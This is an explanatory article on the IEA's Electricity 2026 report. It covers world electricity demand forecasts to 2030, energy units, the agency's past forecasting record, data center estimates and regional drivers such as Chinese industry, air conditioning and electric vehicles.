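# The IEA's Electricity 2026 report: data centers, power demand and grids to 2030

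## What the report is and how to read its numbers

*Electricity 2026* is the International Energy Agency's (IEA) latest annual report on the world's electricity use, the power plants that supply it, the state of the grids, and electricity's costs and emissions. The IEA, a Paris-based organization of 32 member countries, released it on 6 February 2026. The report covers the five years from 2026 through 2030, whereas earlier editions covered three years. It has separate chapters on grids and on flexibility, meaning a power system's ability to match supply and demand as both change.

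The IEA forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by an average of 3.6% a year through 2030, up from 2.8% over the past decade. Much of the increase comes from industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centers (buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI). Emerging economies account for nearly 80% of the growth, and China alone for close to half, but demand is also rising again in richer countries after 15 years of stagnation. Renewables and nuclear power rise from 42% of generation to about half by 2030, and carbon emissions from power plants stay roughly flat. Grids are the weak point, with more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a connection, and the IEA thinks yearly grid investment has to rise by about half from today's $400 billion.

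### The agency and the authors

An oil crisis brought the agency into being. In 1973 and 1974 an embargo by major producers pushed oil prices to record levels, and 17 countries responded by setting up the IEA in 1974 as an autonomous body at the OECD, the Paris-based club of mostly rich economies. The United States, whose government has since threatened to leave, was one of the founders. The agency's first job was to organize a joint response whenever oil supply broke down, and that origin still decides who can join. Under the rules on the IEA's *Membership* page, a candidate must belong to the OECD and hold oil stocks worth 90 days of its net imports, neither of which has much to do with electricity. (The count of 33 members that sometimes appears comes from February 2026, when ministers invited Colombia to join, as the IEA (2026) announced. The membership page still has Colombia among six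 candidates.)

China accounts for about half of the forecast growth but is not a member of the IEA. Like India, it is an "association country", a looser status that the agency has used since 2015 to work with large emerging economies. The IEA still collects energy data from more than 180 countries and uses Chinese official statistics throughout its chapter on demand.

The agency's Electricity Systems and Markets Division prepared the report. Eren Çam, an energy analyst there, designed and directed the study and was one of its four lead authors, with Marc Casanovas, John Moloney and Matthew Davis. Nearly 40 outside experts reviewed it. They came from grid operators and regulators, universities, consultancies, utilities such as EDF and Iberdrola, and the battery company Fluence. Some of those employers stand to gain from more spending on grids and storage, as is common in reviews of this kind.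 The list includes no data center operator or AI company, so the forecasts of data center demand had no named reviewer from those businesses. The IEA notes in a standard disclaimer that the report reflects the views of its Secretariat, the permanent staff, and not necessarily those of the member governments.

Each summer the division follows the main report with a shorter one. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) has revised data for 2025 and new forecasts for only 2026 and 2027, so the February numbers are still the latest in the series for 2028 to 2030.

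### Energy and power

Nearly every number in the report is in gigawatts (GW) or terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it. A terawatt-hour is a unit of energy, the amount produced or used over time. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and household bills are measured in kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant producing 1 GW all year generates 8.76 TWh.

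A data center with a capacity of 100 megawatts (MW), or a tenth of a gigawatt, draws 80 MW if it runs at an average of 80% of capacity. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 700,800 megawatt-hours, or about 0.7 TWh. The world used about 28,200 TWh in 2025, as much as 40,000 such data centers would use in a year.

If the same building ran at 50% of its capacity instead of 80%, it would use 0.44 TWh. Companies usually announce data centers in megawatts or gigawatts, while the IEA forecasts demand in terawatt-hours. Converting announced capacity into expected demand requires assuming how much of its capacity a data center will use, and whether it will be built at all. Power plants also differ in how much of their capacity they use. A gigawatt of solar panels produces nothing at night, so over a year it yields far less energy than a gigawatt of nuclear power. The 2,500 GW of projects awaiting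 connection are even harder to convert, because that total combines solar and wind farms, batteries, and large customers that would only consume electricity.

Even specialists sometimes confuse gigawatts with gigawatt-hours. In its pages on Kenya, the IEA writes that electric motorcycles and other two-wheelers will add 415 GW of electricity demand over five years. It almost certainly meant gigawatt-hours, since Kenya's entire grid reached a record peak of 2.4 GW in July 2025. A load of 415 GW would use about 3,600 TWh over a full year, more than the whole European Union does, while 415 gigawatt-hours is only about 0.4 TWh.

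### From the power plant to the socket

Electricity reaches users in three stages. Power plants, wind farms and solar panels generate it. Transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, which reduces energy losses. Distribution lines then deliver it at lower voltage to homes and most businesses. Very large customers, including many big data centers, often connect directly to the transmission grid.

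The IEA puts world electricity generation in 2025 at 32,001 TWh and demand at 28,199 TWh, about 12% less. Part of the gap is the power sector's own use (the pumps, fans and mills inside power plants), which the IEA's definition of demand excludes. The rest is presumably mostly losses in lines and transformers. A country's or a technology's share of "the world's electricity" therefore depends on which of the two totals is used.

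Power lines don't store electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. In a conventional system, large spinning generators hold the grid's alternating current at a steady frequency, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. It rises if they draw less. Operators correct small deviations within seconds by adjusting the plants' output or using batteries. If a deviation grows too large, equipment disconnects to protect itself, which can worsen the imbalance and cause a blackout.

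Yearly totals don't show a grid's peak load, which is the highest power draw it has to meet in a given period. China's demand in 2025 works out to an average of about 1,100 GW, but on 17 July the national load reached 1,508 GW. (Losses may be counted differently in the two figures, so the comparison is rough.) Heat causes much of the difference. In the southern province of Guangdong, where load peaked at 164 GW in 2025, every degree Celsius above 35 adds 3 to 5 GW. Power companies have to build enough plants and lines for such hours, and much of that capacity sits idle for the rest of the year. A customer who can cut back during those few hours is therefore much easier to serve than one who can't, even if both use the same number of terawatt-hours.

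### Forecasts and scenarios

*Electricity 2026* is separate from the IEA's best-known publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, which comes out every autumn and covers all forms of energy over several decades. People often quote figures from both side by side, but the two reports address different questions. In the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), Tim Gould, the agency's chief energy economist, explains that none of the Outlook's scenarios is a forecast. They all start from the same data and the same assumptions about population and economic growth, but differ in what governments do and how fast technology spreads.

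Evans (2026), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes the three main scenarios of the Outlook published in November 2026. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force, so it effectively assumes that governments drop all their other plans. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that are firmly developed but not yet in force. In the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario, the modelers start from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and work out what it would take to reach it.

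Gould gives an example of how the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios differ. Japan's standards require new cars to use about 4 liters of fuel per 100 km by 2030, and new cars reach that level in both scenarios. They stay there under Current Policies, while under Stated Policies the standards keep tightening and new cars get to about 3 liters by 2050.

*Electricity 2026* makes a single forecast, in which world demand reaches about 33,600 TWh in 2030. The forecast can be checked in 2031, and would be wrong if actual demand were 31,000 TWh. The Net Zero scenario can't be tested this way because it isn't a prediction. A single forecast is easier to defend over five years than over 25, because many of the power plants, factories and grid lines that will matter in 2030 already exist or are under construction. That argument was stronger when the forecast covered only three years.

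### What the forecast rests on

The IEA relies on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for economic growth figures, and uses the IMF's January 2026 update when it compares global electricity demand with growth. The link between the electricity and growth forecasts is closest for India, where the IEA expects demand to rise by 6.4% a year "in line with IMF's GDP forecasts". If the IMF's growth forecast for India is too high, the IEA's electricity forecast probably is too.

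For the European Union, the IEA assumes a moderate rebound of industry. This is a real assumption, because the rebound hadn't happened when the report came out. Industrial electricity use in the EU fell by about 6% in 2022 and again in 2023, rose by a little under 2% in 2024, and was broadly flat in 2025. The assumed recovery contributes around 50 TWh of the roughly 300 TWh that the IEA expects the EU to add by 2030. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, EU growth would be about 1.9% a year instead of 2.3%. So the forecast for Europe would be weaker but wouldn't collapse. (The executive summary rounds the 2.3% to "around 2%", which makes the two cases look alike.)

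Weather is harder to account for. India's demand grew by more than 6% a year for four years, then by only 1.4% in 2025. The IEA attributes the slowdown largely to an early monsoon, which reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps. Weather can also raise demand. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), its announcement of the mid-year update, the IEA warned that a strong El Niño could push demand higher. The February forecast also predates the disruption of gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised the cost of generating power in many regions.

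A few definitions change what the numbers mean:

- "Advanced economies" are the OECD's members plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania. That puts Mexico and Türkiye in the group and leaves Singapore and the Gulf states among the emerging economies.
- Data centers count as part of the buildings sector, along with homes, shops and offices. A statement that "buildings" lead demand growth already includes them.
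- Demand is now net of the power sector's own use. The IEA warns that its figures differ from those in previous editions partly for this reason, so subtracting a number in *Electricity 2025* from one in *Electricity 2026* can produce growth that never took place.

The 2025 figures are also preliminary; for Kenya, for example, the IEA had data only through November. The mid-year update raised world consumption in 2025 to 28,600 TWh, about 400 TWh above the February figure, but left growth at 3%, so the IEA must also have raised its 2024 figure. The revision is more than a third of the forecast increase in world consumption in a typical year, and a reader who compared the two publications without accounting for it would mistake it for new demand.

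*Electricity 2026* discloses little about its overall method. Notes under the charts give data sources, and the annexes contain summary tables, country groupings, abbreviations and units, but no chapter or annex explains how the IEA built the forecast. For the *World Energy Outlook*, by contrast, the IEA publishes its assumptions and detailed information on the model. The summary tables in *Electricity 2026* also give a single value for each region in 2030, with no range. The agency's earlier forecasts are therefore the best available guide to how far off this one might be.

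## Flat demand in rich countries and the forecasts made before 2026

Electricity use in the advanced economies barely changed from about 2009 to the early 2020s, although their economies kept growing. In 2024 they used almost exactly as much as in 2021, according to the IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, the summary of *Electricity 2025*. For most of that period, a forecast of no growth in these countries would have been about right. That assumption stopped being reliable around 2024, and the IEA's recent record shows how hard it has been to find a better way to forecast demand.

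### Why demand stopped growing

Efficiency did most of it. In the IEA's *The mysterious case of disappearing electricity demand* (2019), the agency's analysts Stéphanie Bouckaert and Timothy Goodson calculated that demand in advanced economies would have grown by 1.6% a year after 2010 without efficiency improvements. It actually grew by 0.3%, and in 18 of 30 IEA member countries it fell between 2010 and 2017. (The 1.6% comes from a model, since nobody can observe a world without the improvements.)

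Much of the saving came from minimum performance standards, which are government limits on how much electricity a new refrigerator or motor may use for a given job. A single rule can keep lowering demand for a decade or more as old machines wear out and are replaced by more efficient ones. Bouckaert and Goodson attributed over 40% of the slowdown to efficiency in industry, largely because of standards for electric motors. In *Electricity 2025* the IEA put more stress on lighting and appliances. An LED lamp uses less than a fifth as much electricity as an incandescent bulb for the same light. Most households already owned a refrigerator, a washing machine and a television, so new purchases mostly replaced old ones.

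Industry also changed. Heavy industry's share of industrial electricity use in advanced economies fell from 53% in 2000 to under 45% in 2017, and these countries' share of world steel production halved, from 60% to 30%. World steel output roughly doubled over those years, so rich countries still made about the same tonnage. Most of the growth happened elsewhere, above all in China, so the common description of industry moving abroad is only partly right for steel.

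After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, high energy prices cut industrial production, and EU electricity use fell by about 3% in both 2022 and 2023, to levels last seen two decades earlier.

Electric heating and transport added only 350 TWh of demand in advanced economies between 2000 and 2017, far less than efficiency measures saved. By the end of that period, measures adopted since 2000 were saving almost 1,800 TWh a year. Bouckaert and Goodson expected demand to remain weak. In the IEA's main scenario at the time, it grew by just 0.7% a year in advanced economies to 2040.

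### The computers that were going to need half the grid

Some writers had expected computers to push demand up much earlier. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in *Forbes*. They estimated that the Internet used 8% of US electricity and all digital equipment 13%, and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would need half the grid within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces their calculation that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move 2 megabytes of data.

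Koomey (2000), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, compared these inputs with measurements in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*. Mills assumed that a PC and monitor drew 1,000 watts, but measured machines drew 150 to 200. Koomey estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment accounted for about 3% of US electricity consumption, including the electricity used to manufacture it. He also argued that explosive growth in computer demand should have shown up in US electricity sales, which had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year since, even though the economy was growing faster.

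Data centers used almost 2% of US electricity by 2008, according to *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 studies. US coal generation fell by nearly two-thirds between 1999 and 2023, though Huber and Mills had thought it would have to expand.

Data centers' electricity use then stayed nearly flat through most of the 2010s. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet and colleagues (2020) modeled this use from data on equipment, its efficiency and market structure. The news site Axios reported in *Study* (2020) that, by their estimate, computing in data centers grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while energy use rose by 6%, to 205 TWh. The electricity needed for a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 84%.

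Servers improved, and cooling and other support equipment used less power. Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to cloud providers' very large "hyperscale" data centers. An idle server still draws a good part of its full power, so putting many customers' work on fewer, busier machines saves electricity. A company can only make that move once, though. In Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020), Masanet thought the remaining potential for savings could last "several more years" and warned of a possible sharp rise in energy use later in the decade. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that the combined electricity use of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta did rise sharply, from about 35 TWh in 2018 to more than 110 TWh in 2023.

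Estimates of how flat data centers' electricity use was in the 2010s depend partly on the model, because most governments do not collect statistics on it. Researchers at the Borderstep Institute in Germany put world use in 2018 at 310 to 330 TWh, at least 50% more than Masanet's figure. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton considers these two groups the only ones with credible global models.

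Both are far below another well-known projection, published in 2015 by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of the Chinese technology company Huawei, that data centers would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030 in the expected case and nearly 8,000 TWh in the worst case. They multiplied expected data traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic, assuming different rates of efficiency improvement. Kamiya and Coroamă object that traffic is a poor guide because a data center's electricity use depends mostly on how much computing its servers do. Streaming a film, for example, moves a lot of data with little computation. Andrae and Edler projected 345 to 1,200 TWh for 2020, while later estimates for that year range from about 200 to 380 TWh.

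Andrae cut the expected figure for 2030 to 974 TWh in a 2020 paper, but the old numbers had already spread. The Shift Project, a French think tank, used them to calculate the emissions from video streaming and also confused bytes with bits, an eightfold error. Its result was about 100 times too high, and newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic printed it.

Kamiya and Coroamă strongly criticize the earlier forecasts that failed, but they don't dismiss today's. They conclude that efficiency gains no longer offset growing demand and that the current rise is real.

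### What *Electricity 2024* expected of data centers

In January 2024, the IEA estimated that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency mining had used 460 TWh in 2022 and could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, about as much as Japan, according to *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, the summary of *Electricity 2024*. The summary gave only this figure for 2026, which is near the top of the IEA's range. The body of the report gives the range as 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case of just over 800 TWh, in a passage reproduced in the Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024).

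The starting point of 460 TWh was also high. About 110 TWh of it was cryptocurrency mining, according to IEA 4E, an international research program on efficient equipment. For the remaining 350 TWh, the IEA combined and extrapolated regional studies, including one on the United States from 2016. A separate series of IEA estimates put data center electricity use at 240 to 340 TWh in 2022.

The regional figures also looked high. S&P Global (2024) reported that the IEA expected electricity use by US data centers to rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026. It expected use in the EU to rise by half to 150 TWh, which implies a starting level of about 100 TWh. Later work found that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, and Kamiya and Coroamă put EU use at 50 to 70 TWh that year.

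By July 2024 the IEA was more cautious. Axios' *Heat, AI help spike global power demand* (2024) reports that data centers accounted for 1% to 1.3% of world electricity demand in 2022 and could reach 3% by 2026, but that the agency acknowledged a lot of uncertainty and asked for better data.

Later IEA figures allow a rough check. NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA* gives the agency's count of data center demand as 415 TWh in 2024, excluding cryptocurrency, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand grew by 17% in 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would bring data centers to about 570 TWh in 2026. Adding 110 TWh for cryptocurrency makes 680 TWh, which is within the 2024 range but well below the base case and about a third below the figure that made headlines.

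### The record for total demand

The IEA made four forecasts of world electricity demand between January 2024 and July 2025, two in annual reports and two in mid-year updates. The annual reports give three-year averages, so comparing them with single years is a little unfair.

| Published | Forecast growth | Actual growth so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (*Electricity 2024*) | 3.4% a year in 2024–2026 | 4.4% in 2024, 3% in 2025 |
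| July 2024 (mid-year update) | 4% in 2024, 4% in 2025 | 4.4% in 2024, 3% in 2025 |
| February 2025 (*Electricity 2025*) | 3.9% a year in 2025–2027 | 3% in 2025 |
| July 2025 (mid-year update) | 3.3% in 2025, 3.7% in 2026 | 3% in 2025 |

The 3.9% is from the IEA's *Entering the Age of Electricity*, the July 2025 figures are from its *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds* (2025), and the outcomes are from *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the demand chapter of its *Electricity 2026*.

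The oldest forecast has been the most accurate. It underestimated growth in 2024 and overestimated it in 2025, and these errors mostly canceled, so demand in 2025 was about 0.6% above the forecast path. *Electricity 2025* has been less accurate. It forecast average growth of 3.9% a year from 2025 to 2027, but growth in 2025 was 0.9 percentage points lower, a shortfall of about 250 TWh. Demand would have to grow by more than 4.3% in both 2026 and 2027 to reach the forecast average.

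World electricity demand grew by an average of 2.6% a year from 2015 to 2023. A forecast that simply repeated that rate for 2024 would have missed by 1.8 percentage points, much more than the IEA did. For 2025 it would have missed by only 0.4 points, less than either of the IEA forecasts made between July 2024 and February 2025.

Weather explains part of this, because intense heatwaves raised the use of air conditioning in 2024 and 2025 was milder. Down To Earth's *Global power demand to rise much faster over 2025-26 than past decade* (2025) links to an IEA finding that extreme weather drove 20% of the growth in gas and electricity demand in 2024. Without that 20%, growth would have been about 3.5%, almost exactly what the IEA had forecast in January. Forecasters have to assume roughly normal weather, so it would be harsh to blame them for this.

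Weather isn't the whole story, however, as the forecasts for individual countries show.

| | January 2024 forecast | February 2025 forecast | July 2025 forecast for 2025 | Actual growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% in 2025 | 6% a year in 2025–2027 | 5% | 5.1% |
| India | above 6% a year in 2024–2026 | 6.3% a year in 2025–2027 | 4% | 1.4% |
| United States | 1% a year in 2025–2026 | 2% a year in 2025–2027 | above 2% | 2.1% |

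China accounts for about 60% of the worldwide error in the IEA's demand forecast for 2024. The IEA had expected Chinese demand to grow by 5.1% as the economy came to rely less on heavy industry, but demand grew by 7%, a difference of about 160 TWh. Hot weather and new factories both contributed. Chinese makers of solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles used more than 300 TWh in 2024, about 230 TWh more than three years earlier.

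The IEA then raised its forecast for China to 6% a year, just before industry weakened. Trade restrictions, uncertainty about the world economy and weak demand at home held back Chinese factories in 2025, and growth in electricity demand was close to the 4.9% originally forecast. Uncertain trade policies slowed manufacturing in other countries too. By July 2025 the agency had taken most of this into account, and its remaining error was largely due to India and the early monsoon. India accounts for roughly half of the gap between 3.3% and 3%.

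The IEA revised its forecast for US demand growth in the right direction in February 2025, doubling it from 1% to 2% a year. It did so mainly because it expected more demand from data centers and because the IMF had become more optimistic about the economy.

The IEA's forecasts for EU electricity demand have been too optimistic about recovery. In January 2024 the agency expected demand to return to its 2021 level in 2026 at the earliest. A year later the date was 2027, and in *Electricity 2026* it is 2028. The agency forecast average growth of 2.3% a year for 2024 to 2026, assuming industry would gradually recover, but demand grew by 1.6% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025. It now forecasts 2.3% a year again, with a similar assumption.

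Some critics thought the world forecast was too high when it came out. In e-mc2.gr's *More Renewables, High Emissions as IEA Projects 3.9% Annual Electricity Growth*, the Canadian energy modeler Ralph Torrie warned against extrapolating from a "single year uptick in consumption". He thought forecasters overestimated new sources of demand such as AI, and underestimated both the efficiency gains from electrification and the electricity that a shrinking fossil fuel industry would no longer need.

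The growth figures for 2025 support Torrie's first point, since the IEA had raised its forecast after one very strong year and growth then slowed. They don't settle the argument about AI, because data centers were among the fastest-growing users that year. Extrapolating a recent trend can also produce a forecast that is too low, as the IEA's 2019 projection of 0.7% annual growth in advanced economies now looks to be.

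### The complaint about solar power

The best-known criticism of the IEA's projections is that they were far too low for solar power. The *World Energy Outlook* editions of 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW of solar in 2015. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's journalism site Unearthed, pointed out that the world actually added 50 GW.

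The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the misses in a widely shared chart. Each edition's line starts at the latest actual yearly additions and stays roughly flat, while the real additions climb steeply past one line after another. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey found the pattern puzzling for a mass-produced technology, since such products usually get cheaper as production grows, and lower prices bring more buyers.

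The IEA replied that its scenarios are not forecasts. It repeated this in 2024. That year, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*, some American politicians and analysts were attacking it from the other side for suggesting that demand for oil, gas and coal would each peak before 2030.

That defense is fair for any single edition, because a scenario based on existing policies will come out low if governments adopt new subsidies after the modelers finish. It is weaker when the errors run in the same direction year after year, because the modelers could see that costs kept falling and that each edition had been too low.

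Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. Even in the 2022 net-zero scenario, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040, although the world had already installed 593 GW in 2024. The three researchers advocate a fully renewable energy system and have a competing model with about four times as much solar in 2050, so their view of the future isn't neutral, but anyone can check the errors they found in past projections.

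The *Electricity* reports do contain forecasts, so the IEA can't use the same defense for them. Their recent errors on supply have also favored clean power. In January 2024 the agency expected renewables to overtake coal by early 2025, coal generation to fall by 1.7% a year through 2026, and power plant emissions to drop by more than 2% in 2024. Coal generation and emissions both rose by about 1% that year, and by July 2025, as Evans reported, the IEA expected renewables to pass coal by 2026 "at the latest". Higher demand was probably a large part of the reason, because the new low-emissions generation that was supposed to displace coal had to meet the extra consumption first.

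## The demand forecast of February 2026: how much, where and for what

The IEA expects the world to use 33,594 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 28,199 TWh in 2025. The increase of about 5,400 TWh, or 19%, is slightly more than twice what the EU uses in a year (about 2,500 TWh). Average growth is 3.56% a year, which the agency rounds to 3.6%. Its press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), gives the rate as "more than 3.5%".

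China accounts for nearly half of the forecast increase in demand. Most of the acceleration, though, has to come from other countries, and some of it hasn't started yet. About a quarter of the new demand comes from appliances and equipment in homes, shops and offices, which get much less attention than data centers or electric cars.

### How fast is 3.6%?

World electricity demand grew by 2.8% a year over the past decade, or about 700 TWh a year. The IEA forecasts that it will now grow by 3.6% a year, or about 1,100 TWh a year. The IEA's executive summary, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, describes this as annual growth that is 50% higher. That is roughly right for terawatt-hours, but the percentage rate rises by less than a third. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* confuses the two measures, describing growth of 3.6% a year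 as "approximately 50% faster" than the average of the previous decade.

Even at a constant growth rate, demand would rise by more terawatt-hours each year because the total keeps getting larger. If demand kept growing at 2.8% a year, the world would still add about 4,200 TWh by 2030, more than three-quarters of the forecast increase. The faster growth rate in the forecast adds the other 1,200 TWh.

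World demand grew by 4.4% in 2024, well above the average that the IEA now forecasts, so it would also be wrong to call the forecast growth the fastest in 15 years. In the IEA's report, the 15 years refer to the period when demand stagnated in advanced economies. The agency was more careful in July 2025, when it wrote of "one of the fastest sustained paces in over a decade".

Similar claims in the press often come from other forecasts. Holder, in *Towards an electric future*, reported the fastest growth in 17 years, but was describing an earlier IEA publication. Eleven days after the release of *Electricity 2026*, Jaffe (2026) wrote in *Global electricity demand set to surge in the next three years* that demand would grow at its fastest pace in years for the rest of the decade. The article's figures, nearly 4% a year through 2027 and 3,500 TWh of new demand, come from *Electricity 2025*,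 which the IEA had just replaced with a lower forecast.

### Where the growth is

The table combines the IEA's regional totals with its figures for India and Southeast Asia. The value for Southeast Asia is an estimate from the region's 11% share of growth in Asia Pacific.

| | Added by 2030 (TWh) | Share of world growth | Forecast growth a year, 2026–2030 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,611 | 48% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
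| India | 570 | 11% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| United States | 426 | 8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Southeast Asia | about 420 | 8% | 5.3% | about 3% |
| European Union | 295 | 5% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Middle East | 201 | 4% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Africa | 167 | 3% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Eurasia (mainly Russia) | 124 | 2% | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| All others | about 580 | 11% | – | – |
| World | 5,395 | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

China's demand growth slows from an average of 6.5% a year over the past decade to 4.9%. (The regional chapter gives 6%, but the IEA's terawatt-hour figures work out to 6.5%.) Because China's total demand is now so large, the lower rate still adds more electricity each year, about 520 TWh instead of 450.

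Subtracting China from the world totals leaves forecast demand growth of about 560 TWh a year, compared with about 250 TWh a year over the past decade. The growth rate outside China doubles from roughly 1.4% to 2.8%. It was 3.1% in 2024, a very hot year, but only 1.9% in 2025. Extending recent trends would give a forecast much like the IEA's for China, but a lower one for the rest of the world.

More than half of that extra growth outside China comes from advanced economies. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts their share of growth in world demand at around 5% over the previous decade and 20% in 2025. The agency expects it to stay near 20%. Their contribution rises from about 35 terawatt-hours a year to more than 200.

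Demand has already turned upward in some of these countries but not in all. US demand has grown by 2% or more a year for two years. Japan's demand fell over the past decade, then rose by an estimated 1.6% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by 1.2% a year. It expects household demand to keep falling while demand from industry and commerce grows by 1.8% a year, partly because of new chip factories. Korea's demand was flat in 2025, and the forecast of 1.3% annual growth depends on chip factories and data centers whose effect is not yet visible in the national total.

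Africa adds only 167 TWh, a little over half as much as the EU, though it has more than three times as many people. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and use per person there has barely changed in 30 years. China, by contrast, passed the EU in electricity use per person in 2022, mainly because of its factories. Chinese households still use less than European ones.

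### Homes, shops and offices

Buildings, a category that includes data centers, account for 49% of the forecast growth in world demand, or about 2,600 TWh. Air conditioning, data centers and heat pumps make up almost half of that. The rest, at least 1,300 TWh or about a quarter of the world increase, comes from refrigerators, washing machines, cookers, water heaters, lighting, and the equipment in shops, hotels and hospitals.

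The agency's opening list of drivers names industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centers, but omits the source of this quarter of demand growth. It comes largely from people buying things they didn't have before. A family's first refrigerator adds its full consumption to demand, unlike the replacements that kept demand flat in rich countries. In India, sales of household appliances are growing by more than 10% a year.

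According to the IEA, buildings accounted for nearly 45% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, and data centers for about 70 of the roughly 800 TWh added. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* attributes most of the increase to industry, household appliances and commercial buildings other than data centers.

### Air conditioning

Air conditioners' electricity use depends on how many there are and how long they run, so it rises with both incomes and temperatures. The extra load on a grid for each additional degree is a good indicator of how many air conditioners are installed.

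In Guangdong, each degree above 35°C adds 3 to 5 GW of demand, or 2% to 3% of the province's record peak. Air conditioning makes up more than 40% of the summer peak in cities on China's southern coast such as Shenzhen. Demand on the eastern China grid reached 442 GW on 21 August 2025, and the IEA attributes over 160 GW of that to cooling.

Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, is at an earlier stage but changing faster. An extra degree of heat there now adds five times as much to the daily peak as it did in 2017. The state's load stayed below 31.5 GW in 2025, but the IEA estimates from this relationship that it would have passed 32.5 GW if the early summer had been as hot as in 2024.

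Cooling adds less to yearly demand than these peaks suggest. It accounts for over 20% of India's forecast growth, or at least 115 TWh, and roughly 15% of the growth in Chinese buildings, or about 160 TWh. Together these make up around 5% of the global increase. An air conditioner may run hard for only a few hundred or a few thousand hours a year, but power companies have to build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon.

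In southern India, the share of hours when load is at least 80% of its yearly peak has fallen from two-thirds in 2017 to 17% now. Cooling accounts for only part of that change. Frequent power cuts at peak times used to keep the measured peaks artificially low, and India now has far fewer of them.

### Heat pumps and vehicles

Heat pumps and electric vehicles raise electricity demand by replacing equipment that burns fuel. A heat pump works like an air conditioner in reverse, moving heat from the outside air or the ground into a building. It typically delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so a household that replaces its gas boiler with one uses less energy overall but more electricity. Industry can also use heat pumps, and in March 2025 China published its first national plan for spreading them across the economy. Many governments discourage the switch by taxing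 electricity more heavily than gas.

This substitution is one reason the IEA expects electricity demand to grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand. It expects electricity's share of the energy final users consume to rise from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030. China is already above 27%, twice its share in 2005, while the United States and the EU have stayed just above 20%.

Transport accounts for more than 10% of the forecast growth, or at least 540 TWh. Its share is double that of the past five years, though it had already passed 10% in 2025. The IEA estimates that electric vehicles used 38% more electricity that year than the year before.

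China also leads the growth in electricity demand from transport. Its fleet of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and these cars made up more than 45% of its passenger car sales in 2025. The IEA expects the fleet to triple by 2030. Charging would account for 10% of the growth in China's electricity demand, about 260 TWh, and with railways included, transport would add around 340 TWh. Transport in Europe would add at least 100 TWh.

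If an electric car uses 18 kWh per 100 km and covers 12,000 km a year, it needs 2,160 kWh a year. The 20 million or so electric cars bought in 2025 would then add about 43 TWh to annual demand, and five more years of sales at that level would add about 215 TWh. That is less than half of the world figure of 540 TWh, so the forecast must also assume rising car sales, electric trucks and buses, and more rail traffic.

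### Factories in China

Industry uses about 60% of China's electricity. The IEA separates heavy industry (steel, chemicals, and minerals such as cement and glass) from other industries, and expects those other industries to use close to 1,000 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. That increase is nearly a fifth of the world's growth in demand and more than twice the growth in the United States.

This category is often called light industry, a slightly misleading name because it includes not only textiles and food but also machinery, vehicles, solar panels, batteries, and metals such as aluminum, whose smelters are among the world's largest electricity users. Its electricity demand is growing because factories are producing more and replacing coal or gas with electricity for processes such as heating. Heavy industry contributed 15% to 20% of China's demand growth in the 2010s, but the IEA expects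 it to contribute only about 6% through 2030.

The 1,000 TWh rests on a more cautious assumption than its size suggests, because the IEA in effect assumes that Chinese industrial demand will keep growing at about the slow rate of 2025. That demand grew by 6% in 2023, 5.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. At 3.7% a year, industry as a whole would add about 1,150 TWh by 2030, almost exactly what the IEA's shares imply.

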